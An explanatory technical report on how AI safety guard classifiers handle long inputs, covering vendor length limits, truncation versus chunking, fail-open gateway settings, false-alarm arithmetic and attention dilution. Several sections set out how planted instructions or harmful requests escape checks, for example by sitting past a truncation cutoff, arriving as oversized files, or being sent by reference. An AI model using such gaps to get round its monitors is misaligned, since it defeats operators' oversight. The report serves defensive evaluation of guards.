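# How safety classifiers handle long documents, file attachments and retrieved content

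## How guard models read an input, and what happens when it is too long

A guard model is a classifier that reads the input or output of an AI system and labels it safe or unsafe, often with the name of the policy that the text breaks. Companies that run chatbots, document assistants or AI agents place it next to the protected model, which is the main model that does the work the user asked for.

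A guard can run before or after the protected model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes both positions in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. An input guard reads the prompt first and can stop an attack before the operator has paid for an answer. An output guard reads the answer before it reaches the user, which helps when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful reply. Some products use only one of the two. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request before any output or partway through an answer, and harmless cybersecurity and life-science work can also trigger them.

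Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because the operator pays for the check on every request. Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost but no feature that a user wanted. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier for attacks on AI systems, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta offers the smaller version, which has a slightly lower detection rate, to developers with limited computing resources. Other guards are language models of moderate size, such as those with 4 to 20 billion parameters that *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested on long text.

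### Tokens and context windows

Language models read text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the answer the model is writing counts toward this limit, as does everything in the request, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier messages, attached documents and tool results.

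The guard's window can be far smaller than the protected model's. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four of the latest Claude models. That is nearly 2,000 times the 512-token window of Llama Prompt Guard 2. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 for its own Llama models, so this pairing is only an illustration. Anthropic's *PDF support* estimates that a typical PDF page contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text. By that estimate, the classifier can process a sixth to a third of a page at a time, while the protected model can hold several hundred pages.

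### Two threats that length makes worse

A user may put a harmful request inside a long input, such as one dangerous question in the middle of a technical manual. In this case the user is the attacker, and the guard has to find a request that the protected model should decline.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, email or web page that an AI system reads as part of a task. The user is usually innocent. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé telling an AI screener to shortlist the candidate. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses on long documents in four scenarios, including résumé screening.

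Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its Prompt Shields product, which separates "user prompt attacks" from "document attacks" by who the attacker is and where the text enters. The match is not exact, because Microsoft's user prompt attacks are attempts to override a system's rules, and a person can ask for something harmful without trying to override those rules.

Planted instructions and dangerous requests look different as text. "Recommend this candidate" is harmless in itself but becomes an attack when it appears in a résumé and addresses the machine reading it, so a guard trained on dangerous subject matter is unlikely to flag it. A guard trained to spot planted instructions may in turn pass a plain, polite request for something dangerous. An operator worried about both threats may therefore need two classifiers, each of which has to find a short passage in a long text.

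### The path of a 100,000-token report

Suppose a user uploads a PDF report and asks for a summary. If the report contains 100,000 tokens of text, it is between 33 and 67 pages long by Anthropic's estimate.

The system first has to turn the file into something a model can read. For a PDF, Anthropic's software converts each page into an image, extracts the text, and gives Claude both. If the guard receives only the extracted text, it misses words inside a scanned page, a chart or a screenshot, although the protected model may still read them in the page image. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* explains that the software takes only text from other file types, so Claude cannot read images embedded in them. Losing those images is inconvenient for the user, but the guard doesn't miss anything in them that the protected model can see.

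Next the application assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the conversation so far, the report and the user's question. Anthropic advises developers to put PDFs before the text of a request, so the question comes after 100,000 tokens of report. A guard that reads only the beginning of this prompt misses the question. If the application instead sends the guard only the user's typed message, the guard reads the whole question but none of the report.

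Many systems store a report in pieces and fetch only the few passages that seem relevant, or have an agent open the file with a tool halfway through a task. This text arrives after the input guard has finished. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a software library that adds checks to AI applications, lists separate checkpoints for user input, retrieved passages, tool calls and output, and notes that input and output checks are the most common. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a retrieval check can reject or alter a passage before the main model receives it. Without one, retrieved text may go unchecked until an output guard scans the answer it influenced. Microsoft suggests that customers whose shields miss attacks check whether they are scanning the points where attacks enter.

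With a 512-token window and no splitting, the guard reads about half of one percent of the report. Other defenses can make the input longer. Microsoft's optional Spotlighting feature re-encodes documents so that the protected model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's own words. The encoding adds tokens, which can push a large document past an input limit.

Finally, the guard returns a label, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. What happens next depends on the settings. Prompt Shields customers, for example, can choose to block a flagged input or only annotate it. If they choose annotation, the system records the attack but still lets the text through.

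### Four ways to handle an overlong input

An operator can refuse an input that is too long. Anthropic does this when a request exceeds the protected model's limit, returning the error "prompt is too long". Refusing inputs that exceed the guard's limit would leave no text unchecked, but with a 512-token guard it would also reject almost every document people upload.

Truncation keeps only part of the input, usually the beginning, and needs just one call to the guard. However, the label doesn't show how much of the text the guard checked, so a "safe" label based on the first third of a page looks the same as one based on the whole report. Someone can also evade the check by putting harmful text after the cutoff.

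Chunking splits the input into segments that the guard classifies separately. Meta recommends it for Llama Prompt Guard 2, with the segments scanned in parallel. The operator then needs a way to combine the labels. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both test the any-segment rule, which flags the whole input if the guard flags any segment. Segments can overlap, so that a sentence cut by one boundary appears whole in the next segment. They overlap when the stride, the distance between the starts of successive segments, is shorter than the segment. Chunking lets the guard read every word, but it multiplies the number of calls, adds a chance of a false alarm with each segment, and can hide a meaning that is clear only when the segments are read together.

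The remaining option is a classifier that reads the whole input at once. This can be a guard model with a long context window or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states. However, a guard model that accepts a long input can still misclassify it.

Chen and colleagues placed labeled passages, some safe and some unsafe, in neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 66.1% of the unsafe inputs at the shortest length and 14.5% at the longest. At 32,768 words it still returned a properly formatted verdict every time, so nothing in its output would have warned an operator. WildGuard-7B's failure was easier to notice because about 40% of its outputs at that length did not follow the required format. Across 15 guard configurations, the share of unsafe inputs caught fell by 50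 percentage points on average, while the share of safe inputs correctly passed fell by only about one. Results varied widely, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B falling only from 83.7% to 68.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to dilution, meaning that detection weakens as the unsafe text becomes a smaller share of the input.

Headline accuracy figures for guard models can easily miss problems with long inputs. Artificial Analysis ranks guards on three public datasets, ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest, whose prompts average roughly 28, 8 and 75 words respectively, according to Chen and colleagues. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a high rank about how well a guard would handle a 60-page report.

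### Measuring the errors

Most figures in this field are one of four measures, which a small example can define. Suppose a guard model gives each of nine documents a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags any document that scores above 0.5.

| Documents | Scores | Flagged | Resulting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 unsafe | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 3 | unsafe recall 75%, false negative rate 25% |
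| 5 safe | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | false positive rate 20% |

Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags. The false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guard flags.

All three depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it to 0.25, the guard catches all four unsafe documents, but it now flags two of the five safe ones. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the guard scores a random unsafe input above a random safe one. Pairing each unsafe document in the table with each safe one gives 20 pairs. The unsafe document scores higher in 17, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give about 0.5. AUROC measures only how well a guard ranks inputs, so an operator still has to pick a threshold, and one chosen on short prompts may work badly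 on long documents.

Recall and the false positive rate need to be reported together, because a detector can score perfectly on one and still be useless in practice. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, one detector missed no attacks because it flagged every synthetic document, clean or contaminated, and another raised no false alarms because it flagged none.

Even a low false positive rate can mean many wrongly flagged documents, because most uploads are harmless. If ten of 10,000 uploads are unsafe, a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches nine of them and also flags about 100 harmless documents.

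### What different kinds of evidence can show

Product documentation is good evidence of the limits a vendor sets and the set-up it recommends, but it does not establish how accurate a guard is within those limits or whether customers follow the advice. A documented limit makes it possible to calculate how much text goes unread, or how false alarms add up over many segments. These calculations are only as good as their assumptions, such as that a guard's errors on neighboring segments are independent.

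Chen and colleagues kept the same passages and changed the amount of text around them, so they could attribute the fall in detection to the surrounding text. However, they acknowledge that they relied mainly on synthetic samples, which are less realistic. Benchmarks built from papers, résumés, emails and code are closer to ordinary use, but the one by Liu and colleagues gives the model a complete document in a single call, which leaves out agents that gather text over many steps. It also has 100 synthetic documents per scenario, so its margin of error can reach almost 10 percentage points, and small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

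A reported case shows that a failure was possible in a real product, but not how often such failures happen. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the guard misjudged the text or never received it. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the defenses, can demonstrate a weakness, but testers who find none may only have run out of time or ideas. Almost nobody except the developers can measure their classifiers on real traffic, and the developers decide which of those figures to publish.

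## What product documentation says about length limits

Companies that sell guard models usually publish how much text one call may contain, and some explain what happens to longer inputs. Google Cloud documents Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses for attacks, harmful content and sensitive data. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists the limits for the product of the same name, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* covers Guardrails, the safety filters on Amazon's platform for running AI models. OpenAI describes its free moderation service in a developer guide.

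Anyone can also download and run an open detector, though some require accepting a license first. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which is separate from LongPIBench, tested fifteen of these detectors on the text that AI agents receive from tools and listed the settings of each. The last four rows of the table come from that list.

| Guard | Stated limit | Longer inputs | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
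| Google Cloud, Model Armor | 65,536 tokens for most filters, about 130,000 for sensitive data | "Match found" or "execution skipped" | Screens text in PDF and Office files, skips files over 4 MB |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters of prompt and 10,000 of documents per call | Error | Takes documents as plain text |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | 25 to 200 "text units" per second for content filters, no limit per document | No stated rule | No stated rule |
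| OpenAI, moderation | None stated for text | No stated rule | Takes text, and images up to 20 MB |
| Prompt Guard 1, Prompt Guard 2 (two sizes) | 512 tokens | Splitting | Text only |
| Sheltron | 1,024 tokens | Splitting with overlap | Text only |
| ProtectAI (three versions), JasperLS, TestSavant-L, PIGuard, Prismor | 512 tokens | Truncation | Text only |
| Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs, Qualifire Sentinel, Sentinel v2 | 2,048 tokens | Truncation | Text only |

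### How Model Armor's limit grew

Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for May 28, 2025 give a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters. A Google Cloud overview that was online in June 2025 gives that limit only for the filter that looks for prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). It lists 10,000 tokens for harmful content and 130,000 for sensitive data.

The same overview warned that detection became less accurate when a text exceeded the limit, and that the service returned no error. The limit was then 2,000 tokens, which is 2% of the 100,000-token report in the previous section. An operator could have sent the whole report and received a clean result with no warning that it was too long.

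On July 28, 2025, Google Cloud raised the prompt-injection filter's limit to 10,000 tokens and introduced a separate result for incomplete checks. Under the current rules, a filter returns "match found" whenever it detects something, even if the input is too long. If it detects nothing, it returns "no match found" for an input within the limit and "execution skipped" for a longer one, with a message that the input exceeded the token limit.

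A filter can return either "execution skipped" or a match for an overlong input, so it presumably reads at least part of the input, although "execution skipped" suggests that it never ran. Suppose the filter reads from the beginning, and someone has planted an instruction near the end of the 100,000-token report. The operator gets "execution skipped", which means "unknown", because a clean report of the same length gets the same result. If the operator's software blocks only on "match found", the report goes through, and the operator is no better off than under the rules of June 2025.

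An "execution skipped" result can conceal a match in one situation. Since September 2026, customers have been able to write exclusion rules listing words or patterns that should not trigger an alarm. Google Cloud applies these rules only to about the first 130,000 tokens of an input. If the input is longer and a filter detects something that no rule excludes in that first part, the service returns "execution skipped" because it cannot confirm whether a rule applies further on. The operator has to read the accompanying message to tell which kind of skip occurred.

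On August 25, 2026, Google Cloud raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for detecting prompt injection, harmful content and child sexual abuse material. In May 2025 the limit was 2,000 tokens. The new limit is about 22 to 44 pages of a PDF, by Anthropic's estimate. It still covers only about two thirds of the 100,000-token report, and about a fifteenth of what a protected model with a one-million-token window can read.

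The new 65,536-token limit applies to the service, and the classifier inside it may have a different context window. Google Cloud does not disclose whether one classifier reads all the text at once or the service splits the text and combines the results. The two designs have different weaknesses, so customers need to know which one the service uses.

The same uncertainty applies to streaming, which became generally available in July 2026. An application can send text to Model Armor in chunks, and Google Cloud sets no token limit in the real-time version of this mode. (A buffered version keeps the usual limits.) Streaming would let an operator submit the entire report, but the documentation doesn't specify how much earlier text the filter uses when it evaluates a new chunk.

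Model Armor also has two limits that aren't measured in tokens. It checks only the first 256 web addresses in an input for malicious links, and it skips files and images larger than 4 MB. At four characters per token, 4 MB of plain English text is about a million tokens, so a text file will reach the token limit long before the size limit. A scanned document can reach the size limit first because page images take up far more space than words, so Model Armor might skip even a short scanned contract. Image screening became available only in June 2026, as a preview.

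### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Prompt Shields accepts far less text per call than Model Armor. Its limit of 10,000 characters is about 2,500 tokens, or one to two pages. But an application that sends more gets an error, so its developer finds out at once. The figure comes from a guide to a 2024 preview version. Microsoft's 2026 *Prompt Shields* page refers readers elsewhere for the exact limit but still lists overlong text as a cause of the "400 Bad Request" error. TrueFoundry, which makes software for routing requests to AI models, still gave the limit as 10,000 characters in August 2026.

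A developer can get around the limit by splitting the text into chunks. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a product that does this automatically, sending at most 10,000 characters per call and checking every chunk without truncating any text. The 100,000-token report would need at least 40 calls. The product makes them one after another, with no cap on their number and no overall deadline, so a user who uploads a long document may wait a long time for an answer.

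A higher length limit does not guarantee that a guard checks more of what people upload. An operator who splits long documents before sending them to Prompt Shields covers all of the text, while one who sends whole documents to Model Armor and ignores an "execution skipped" result may cover only part of it.

Amazon limits how fast customers can submit text. As of May 2026, AWS's quota list allowed the content filters to process 200 text units per second in some regions and as few as 25 in others, though customers can request more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reported that the limit on calls had doubled from 25 to 50 per second, and in the 2026 list it is 100 in nine regions. The list does limit length for one other check, which compares an answer with its source documents. The source can be up to 100 text units long in two US regions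 and 50 elsewhere.

A rate limit may still act as a length limit. The developer giulio-leone reported in *feat(guardrails): chunk large Bedrock guardrail requests to avoid 429*, a proposed change to gateway software, that Amazon's service rejects calls of more than 25,000 characters with a "too many requests" error. That would match the lowest quota, 25 text units per second, if one unit is 1,000 characters. In that case a single long document would exceed one second's allowance, and the maximum length would depend on the customer's region and quota. This is one developer's account, so an operator should test the limit before relying on it.

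Neither OpenAI's moderation guide nor its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a maximum text length. The public test sets named in the latter consist largely of tweets, forum posts and Reddit comments. The only published figure of this kind is on OpenAI's page for *text-moderation*, an older, text-only model, which lists a maximum output of 32,768 tokens. A classifier that returns a few scores has no obvious use for such a long output, so the figure may be a mislabeled input limit, but it would be a poor basis for designing a system.

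OpenAI's current moderation model checks for several categories of harm only in text, including "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes. If a developer sends a scanned page as an image with no accompanying text, OpenAI returns a score of zero for those categories. The zero means the model did not check for them, but it looks the same as a confident finding that the page is harmless. To get a real score, the developer has to extract the text from the page first.

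OpenAI can also return moderation scores with a generated answer. The scores cover tool results, through which much retrieved content reaches the model, but not tool names or descriptions.

Smaller vendors have published tight limits too. Glasswall sells a prompt-injection detector for English prose of 10 to 512 tokens. As of September 2025, Pangea limited its AI Guard to 20 KiB of text, or roughly 5,000 tokens.

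### Which open detectors split and which truncate

Ten of the fifteen detectors Liu tested have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024, and four have 2,048. Even the largest window holds only about one page of a PDF. Liu set up each detector according to its model card, the description its maker publishes with it.

Only four of the cards prescribe splitting long inputs. The cards for Meta's three Prompt Guard models specify 512-token segments. Sheltron's card specifies 1,024-token segments that start every 768 tokens, so neighboring segments share 256 tokens. For these four models, Liu used the highest segment score, which has the same effect as the any-segment rule. Liu truncated long inputs for the other eleven models.

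Truncation can also break a detector. Prismor is a small language model that takes its input as a chat prompt, ending with a marker that tells it to answer. The instructions on its model card truncate the whole prompt at 512 tokens, so an operator who followed them would give the detector the beginning of a long document without the marker that prompts a verdict. Liu departed from the card and shortened only the text under examination, which kept the marker in place.

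Sometimes the set-up limits how much text a model reads. Liu also used two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether a tool's output contained a planted instruction. Both can read long documents, but Liu gave them at most 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens.

Software around a detector can make up for the detector's short context window. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user gabrieleai complained that a detector missed planted instructions after a long stretch of ordinary text. A maintainer replied that the underlying model's limited context was one reason. The maintainer preferred to handle long text in the software that runs the model, and pointed to code in Protect AI's LLM Guard toolkit, which doesn't come with the detector.

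The length of a detector's window is a poor predictor of its accuracy. Liu built a test from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and set the detectors' thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the injected outputs and Sentinel v2 caught 20.8%, although both have a window of 2,048 tokens. Prismor, whose window is a quarter as long, caught 72.2%. Liu did not vary the length of the inputs, so these results do not show how any of the detectors would perform on a long report.

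### Failing open and failing closed

When a guard cannot check an input, the operator's system can either fail closed, which blocks the input, or fail open, which lets it through. Failing closed is safer, but it also blocks harmless long documents, and the whole product may stop working if the guard goes down. Failing open keeps the product available, but an attacker can get past the guard by making the check fail, for example with an oversized file.

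Many companies make this choice in a gateway, which is software that passes requests from an application to an AI model and can send them to a guard on the way. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how one such gateway works with Google's service. By default, the gateway fails closed, blocking a request if a document is larger than 4 MB, if it cannot decode the file, or if Model Armor returns an error. Operators can change one setting to make it fail open in all these cases, so that the documents reach the model unscanned.

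Some attachments never pass through the gateway. An application can upload a file to the model provider in advance and put only its identifier in the request, or it can supply a web or cloud-storage address, and the provider then retrieves the file. The gateway receives only the identifier or address, so it has no document to send to the guard, however large the guard's window is.

LiteLLM also blocks these requests by default. According to its documentation, though, Google recommends attaching files by reference on Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models. If a customer follows that advice and also uses Model Armor through the gateway, every request with such an attachment fails. LiteLLM offers a narrower setting that lets file references through unscanned but still blocks requests when a document is too large or the service returns an error. I expect many operators to turn it on, because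 otherwise their products would reject users' files.

 

To close the gap, an operator would have to scan each file at another point, such as when the user uploads it.

Some content goes unchecked even under the strict default. LiteLLM passes images through unscanned because the part of Model Armor it uses for files does not support them. It also passes through images and audio in tool results without scanning them, and it began scanning attached documents only in version 1.92.0. Fiddler, which sells a competing guard, accepts images, tool definitions and metadata but never scans them. None of these omissions counts as a failed check, so a fail-closed rule does not apply to them.

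An application can also fail open by accident. When it asks OpenAI for an answer and moderation scores together, the model generates the answer regardless of the scores. If the moderation step cannot finish, the response may contain an error in place of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops when it finds this error, but an application that doesn't check for it could show the user an unmoderated answer.

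## What arithmetic predicts about cutting and splitting

Take a 100,000-token document and a classifier with a 512-token window, the commonest size among the open detectors that Liu tested.

### Truncation, segments and overlap

With truncation, the guard reads only about 0.5% of the document, so a 50-token passage placed uniformly at random has just under a 0.5% chance of falling entirely within that part.

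Splitting the 100,000-token document into disjoint 512-token segments takes 196 calls to the guard (100,000 ÷ 512 = 195.3), the last for only 160 tokens. For overlapping segments, let L be the length of the document, W the length of a segment and S the stride. The first segment covers W tokens and each further one adds S, so the number of segments is ⌈(L − W)/S⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. A stride of 256 gives 389 + 1 = 390 segments. The guard then processes almost every token twice, which takes about twice the compute.

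In return, overlap guarantees that every short passage reaches the guard whole. A passage is certain to fit inside some segment only if it is at most W − S + 1 tokens long, which is 257 here. In the worst case, the last segment to start at or before the passage's first token starts S − 1 tokens earlier, which leaves W − S + 1 tokens for the passage. Earlier segments end sooner, so they contain no more of it. For disjoint segments the formula gives 1, because a boundary can split any passage of two tokens or more.

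A longer passage of m tokens may still fit by chance, with probability (W − m + 1)/S, if m is no larger than W. At a stride of 256, a 400-token passage stays whole 44% of the time. Disjoint 512-token segments keep a 50-token passage whole 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried disjoint segments as short as 64 words, which would keep a 50-word passage whole only 23% of the time. A cut passage may still trigger the guard, since one of the two segments contains at least half of it.

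The table shows what a shorter stride costs. Its last two columns assume that the guard's errors on different segments are independent.

| Stride | Segments | Longest passage certain to fit | Document false positive rate if 0.1% of harmless segments are flagged | If 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (disjoint) | 196 | 1 token | 18% | 86% |
| 384 | 261 | 129 tokens | 23% | 93% |
| 256 | 390 | 257 tokens | 32% | 98% |
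| 128 | 779 | 385 tokens | 54% | over 99.9% |

A larger window can give the same guarantee with fewer calls. Sheltron's 1,024-token segments with a stride of 768 match the 257-token guarantee of 512-token segments with a stride of 256, but they need only 130 calls and process a third fewer tokens. However, each larger segment surrounds a short passage with more unrelated text.

### How false alarms build up

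Under the any-segment rule, a harmless document passes only if all n of its segments pass. If the guard flags a harmless segment with probability f, and its errors are independent, the whole document passes with probability (1 − f)^n, so the document's false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 196 segments, an f of 0.1% gives a document false positive rate of about 18%, and an f of 1% gives about 86%. At the lower rate, the guard would wrongly flag about 1,800 of 10,000 harmless uploads of this length.

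Truncation avoids this because it makes only one call, so the false positive rate per document stays at f. Comparing only false positive rates would therefore favor truncation, even though it leaves 99.5% of the text unread.

False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose a document has one unsafe segment, which the guard flags 80% of the time, and 195 harmless ones. At an f of 1%, the any-segment rule flags 97% of such documents, often because of a harmless segment. An evaluation that checks only the document's label would count all of these flags as successes.

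To keep the document rate at 1%, the operator needs an f of 1 − 0.99^(1/196), or about 0.005%, which is one false alarm in roughly 19,500 harmless segments. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, give this formula as the Šidák correction for independent tests. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the target rate by the number of tests, gives almost the same answer here and holds however the errors are related.

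Even if the guard raised no false alarms, an operator would need to test it on about 58,500 independent harmless segments to be 95% confident that f is low enough. A simpler method is to run the guard on several hundred harmless documents, record the highest segment score in each, and set the threshold from those scores. This doesn't require errors within a document to be independent, but the documents must resemble what users upload.

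Errors within a document are likely to be correlated, because neighboring segments share a topic and style, and overlapping ones share words. If the guard flagged either all of a document's segments or none, the document's false-alarm rate would equal f. The rate can never exceed n × f. For 196 segments and an f of 0.1%, the possible range is 0.1% to 19.6%, so the 18% estimate, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case. If false alarms came in runs of four, the document would behave like 49 independent segments and the rate would be about 5%.

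Correlation can also concentrate false alarms on a few users. Suppose the guard flags 10% of segments in security manuals and none in other documents, and 1% of uploads are security manuals. The average f is still 0.1%, and the document rate is 1% instead of 18%. But the guard will flag virtually every long manual that a security engineer uploads.

Measurements in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) fit the formula well. The paper's detector, DeFuse, looks for planted instructions that wait for a later trigger. It scores 15-word windows that start every five words, and the highest score becomes the document's score. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 30.6% of harmless 100-word documents (18 windows), 85.6% of 500-word documents (98 windows) and 98.4% of 1,000-word documents (198 windows). With a constant false-positive rate of 2% per window, the formula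 gives 30.5%, 86.2% and 98.2%.

This fit doesn't show that the errors were independent, because clustered false alarms would produce the same curve with a lower effective rate per window. The documents were also slices of one pooled collection of emails, so they varied less than real uploads. Still, AUROC stayed at 0.9978 or higher at every length tested, so the detector could still rank the documents and the problem was the fixed threshold. Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold for length.

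### Maximum, mean and top-k scores

The any-segment rule effectively uses the maximum segment score. An operator could instead average all the scores, or only the k highest (top-k scoring).

Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple instance learning. They label a "bag" of items, here a document, from the scores of its items. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) describes the usual assumption, that a bag is positive if at least one item is. This assumption suits a document with a single planted instruction. The next table applies the three rules to 196 segments, each scoring 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

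| Document | Maximum | Top-5 average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one segment at 0.80 by mistake | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.054 |
| One unsafe segment at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.055 |
| Weak signs of harm in 40 segments at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.121 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum catches the unsafe segment but also flags the harmless document. The mean is low for both. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off, in which many negative items can hide a few positive ones in an average, while one mistaken score can determine the maximum. The mean and the top-5 average are both highest for the document with weak, widespread signs.

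Suppose scores for harmless segments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator wants a 1% document false positive rate and 90% recall. If unsafe content raises the score of just one of the 196 segments, that score must rise by about 5.2 standard deviations to meet those targets using the maximum score, or about 50 using the mean. If it raises every segment's score equally, the required rise is 1.6 standard deviations using the maximum and 0.26 using the mean.

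*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the maximum with a sum of squared scores. To detect one strong signal among p measurements, the maximum needs a strength on the order of √(2 log p), whereas the sum of squares needs at least p^(1/4), which grows much faster. In the example above, squaring the scores before adding them would reduce the required rise from about 50 to about 9 standard deviations, which is still more than the maximum needs.

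Top-k scoring and requiring at least two flagged segments are both compromises. With independent errors and an f of 0.1%, the two-flag rule cuts the document false positive rate from 18% to 1.7%. But if segments don't overlap, an unsafe passage that fits inside one segment can trigger an alarm only if the guard also flags another segment. Overlap often puts the unsafe passage in two segments, but it does the same to a harmless sentence that the guard mistakes for an attack, which can then cause a false alarm on its own.

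Li and Fithian note that a test based on the fifth-largest score has almost no power against one or two very strong signals. They show that the maximum performs as well as the best possible test in many cases where signals are rare and vary in strength. They recommend a hybrid of the maximum and a sum of squares when nobody knows how widespread the signal is. The maximum is therefore a sensible default for short planted instructions, provided the operator sets the threshold according to the number of segments.

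### Why surrounding text dilutes a signal

A guard with a long context window can read the whole document in one call, so false alarms don't accumulate over many calls. But the rest of the text can then weaken an unsafe passage's effect on the guard's verdict.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token influences a result. The model gives every token a relevance score, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each of these numbers by their sum. This calculation, called softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

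If one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of N irrelevant tokens, its share of attention is e^Δ/(e^Δ + N). With Δ fixed at 5, that share falls from 22.5% among 511 irrelevant tokens to 1.5% among 10,000 and 0.15% among 99,999.

To keep a share p of the attention, the token needs an advantage of ln N + ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For half of the attention, this is ln N, or 6.2 in a 512-token segment and 11.5 in the full document. Every tenfold increase in irrelevant text raises the required advantage by 2.3 points.

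Real scores vary, which makes the task harder because some irrelevant tokens will score high by chance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the result to irrelevant tokens with random scores. If those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the relevant token must score another 2 points above their average.

A passage usually has more than one relevant token, which reduces the advantage each one needs. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), the advantage needed by a group of equally relevant tokens depends on the ratio of irrelevant to relevant tokens. A 50-token passage in the full document needs an advantage of 7.6 points to get half of the attention, compared with 11.5 for a single token. The model thus predicts that a passage's share of the text matters more than the text's length, which is consistent with the dilution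 that Chen and colleagues measured.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary cannot keep producing larger advantages indefinitely as documents get longer, because its scores have an upper and a lower bound. Each token's share of attention must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

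But the bound may lie far beyond 100,000 tokens. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in Google's Gemma 2B model as it processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads, which each calculate their own set of shares, and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. In the toy model, an advantage of 5.7 gives one token about 0.3% of the attention in the full document, but an advantage of 14.8 gives it 96%. A few heads with large gaps could therefore still detect a short passage, if training has made them respond to the right thing.

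Some developers multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that a factor proportional to log n is right when all the irrelevant tokens score the same fixed amount below the top, but not in general. The best factor depends on how many other tokens score close to the top. Under the assumptions of *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), longer inputs contain more near matches, and the factor has to grow as a power of n. A chemistry handbook might pose this problem for a guard, since it contains many harmless sentences that resemble a dangerous request. If the factor is too large, the model attends to one token and ignores the rest.

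The toy model explains the direction of the effect but cannot predict how many attacks a guard will miss, because a transformer combines many heads over many layers, and even a small share of attention may be enough for a correct verdict. With splitting, each token competes for attention with at most 511 others, however long the document is. But the operator must then use 196 scores to find one unsafe segment, which leads to false alarms.

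Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, state this trade-off as a general rule. If a model's loss of accuracy grows faster than the length of the input, and the loss per segment stays bounded, then splitting must be more accurate than processing the input whole beyond some length. The first condition is an assumption that must be tested for each model. They also identify tasks for which splitting falls short however good the model is, because the answer depends on several segments at once.

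### Meaning that no single segment contains

A small example proves that segment scores can lose such an answer completely. Suppose the first segment of a document contains statement A1 or A2, and the second contains B1 or B2. The document is unsafe if the numbers match and safe if they differ. Medicines can work like this when each is safe alone but certain pairs are dangerous.

If the four possible documents are equally common, half of the documents containing A1 are unsafe, so the most accurate probability a guard can give from A1 alone is 0.5. The same is true of A2, B1 and B2. Every document therefore receives two scores of 0.5. Any rule for combining them gives safe and unsafe documents the same result, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

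Giving the statements different scores does not rescue the usual rules:

- **Maximum:** To flag A1 with B1, the guard must flag A1 or B1 on its own. It will then also flag A1 with B2, or A2 with B1, and both of those documents are safe.
- **Mean:** The two unsafe documents contain the same four statements as the two safe ones, so their scores have the same total. Both unsafe documents cannot be above the threshold while both safe ones are at or below it.

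With only two segments, top-k scoring is the same as one of these rules. A more elaborate rule could work if each score encoded a particular statement, but the scores would then identify content instead of measuring danger.

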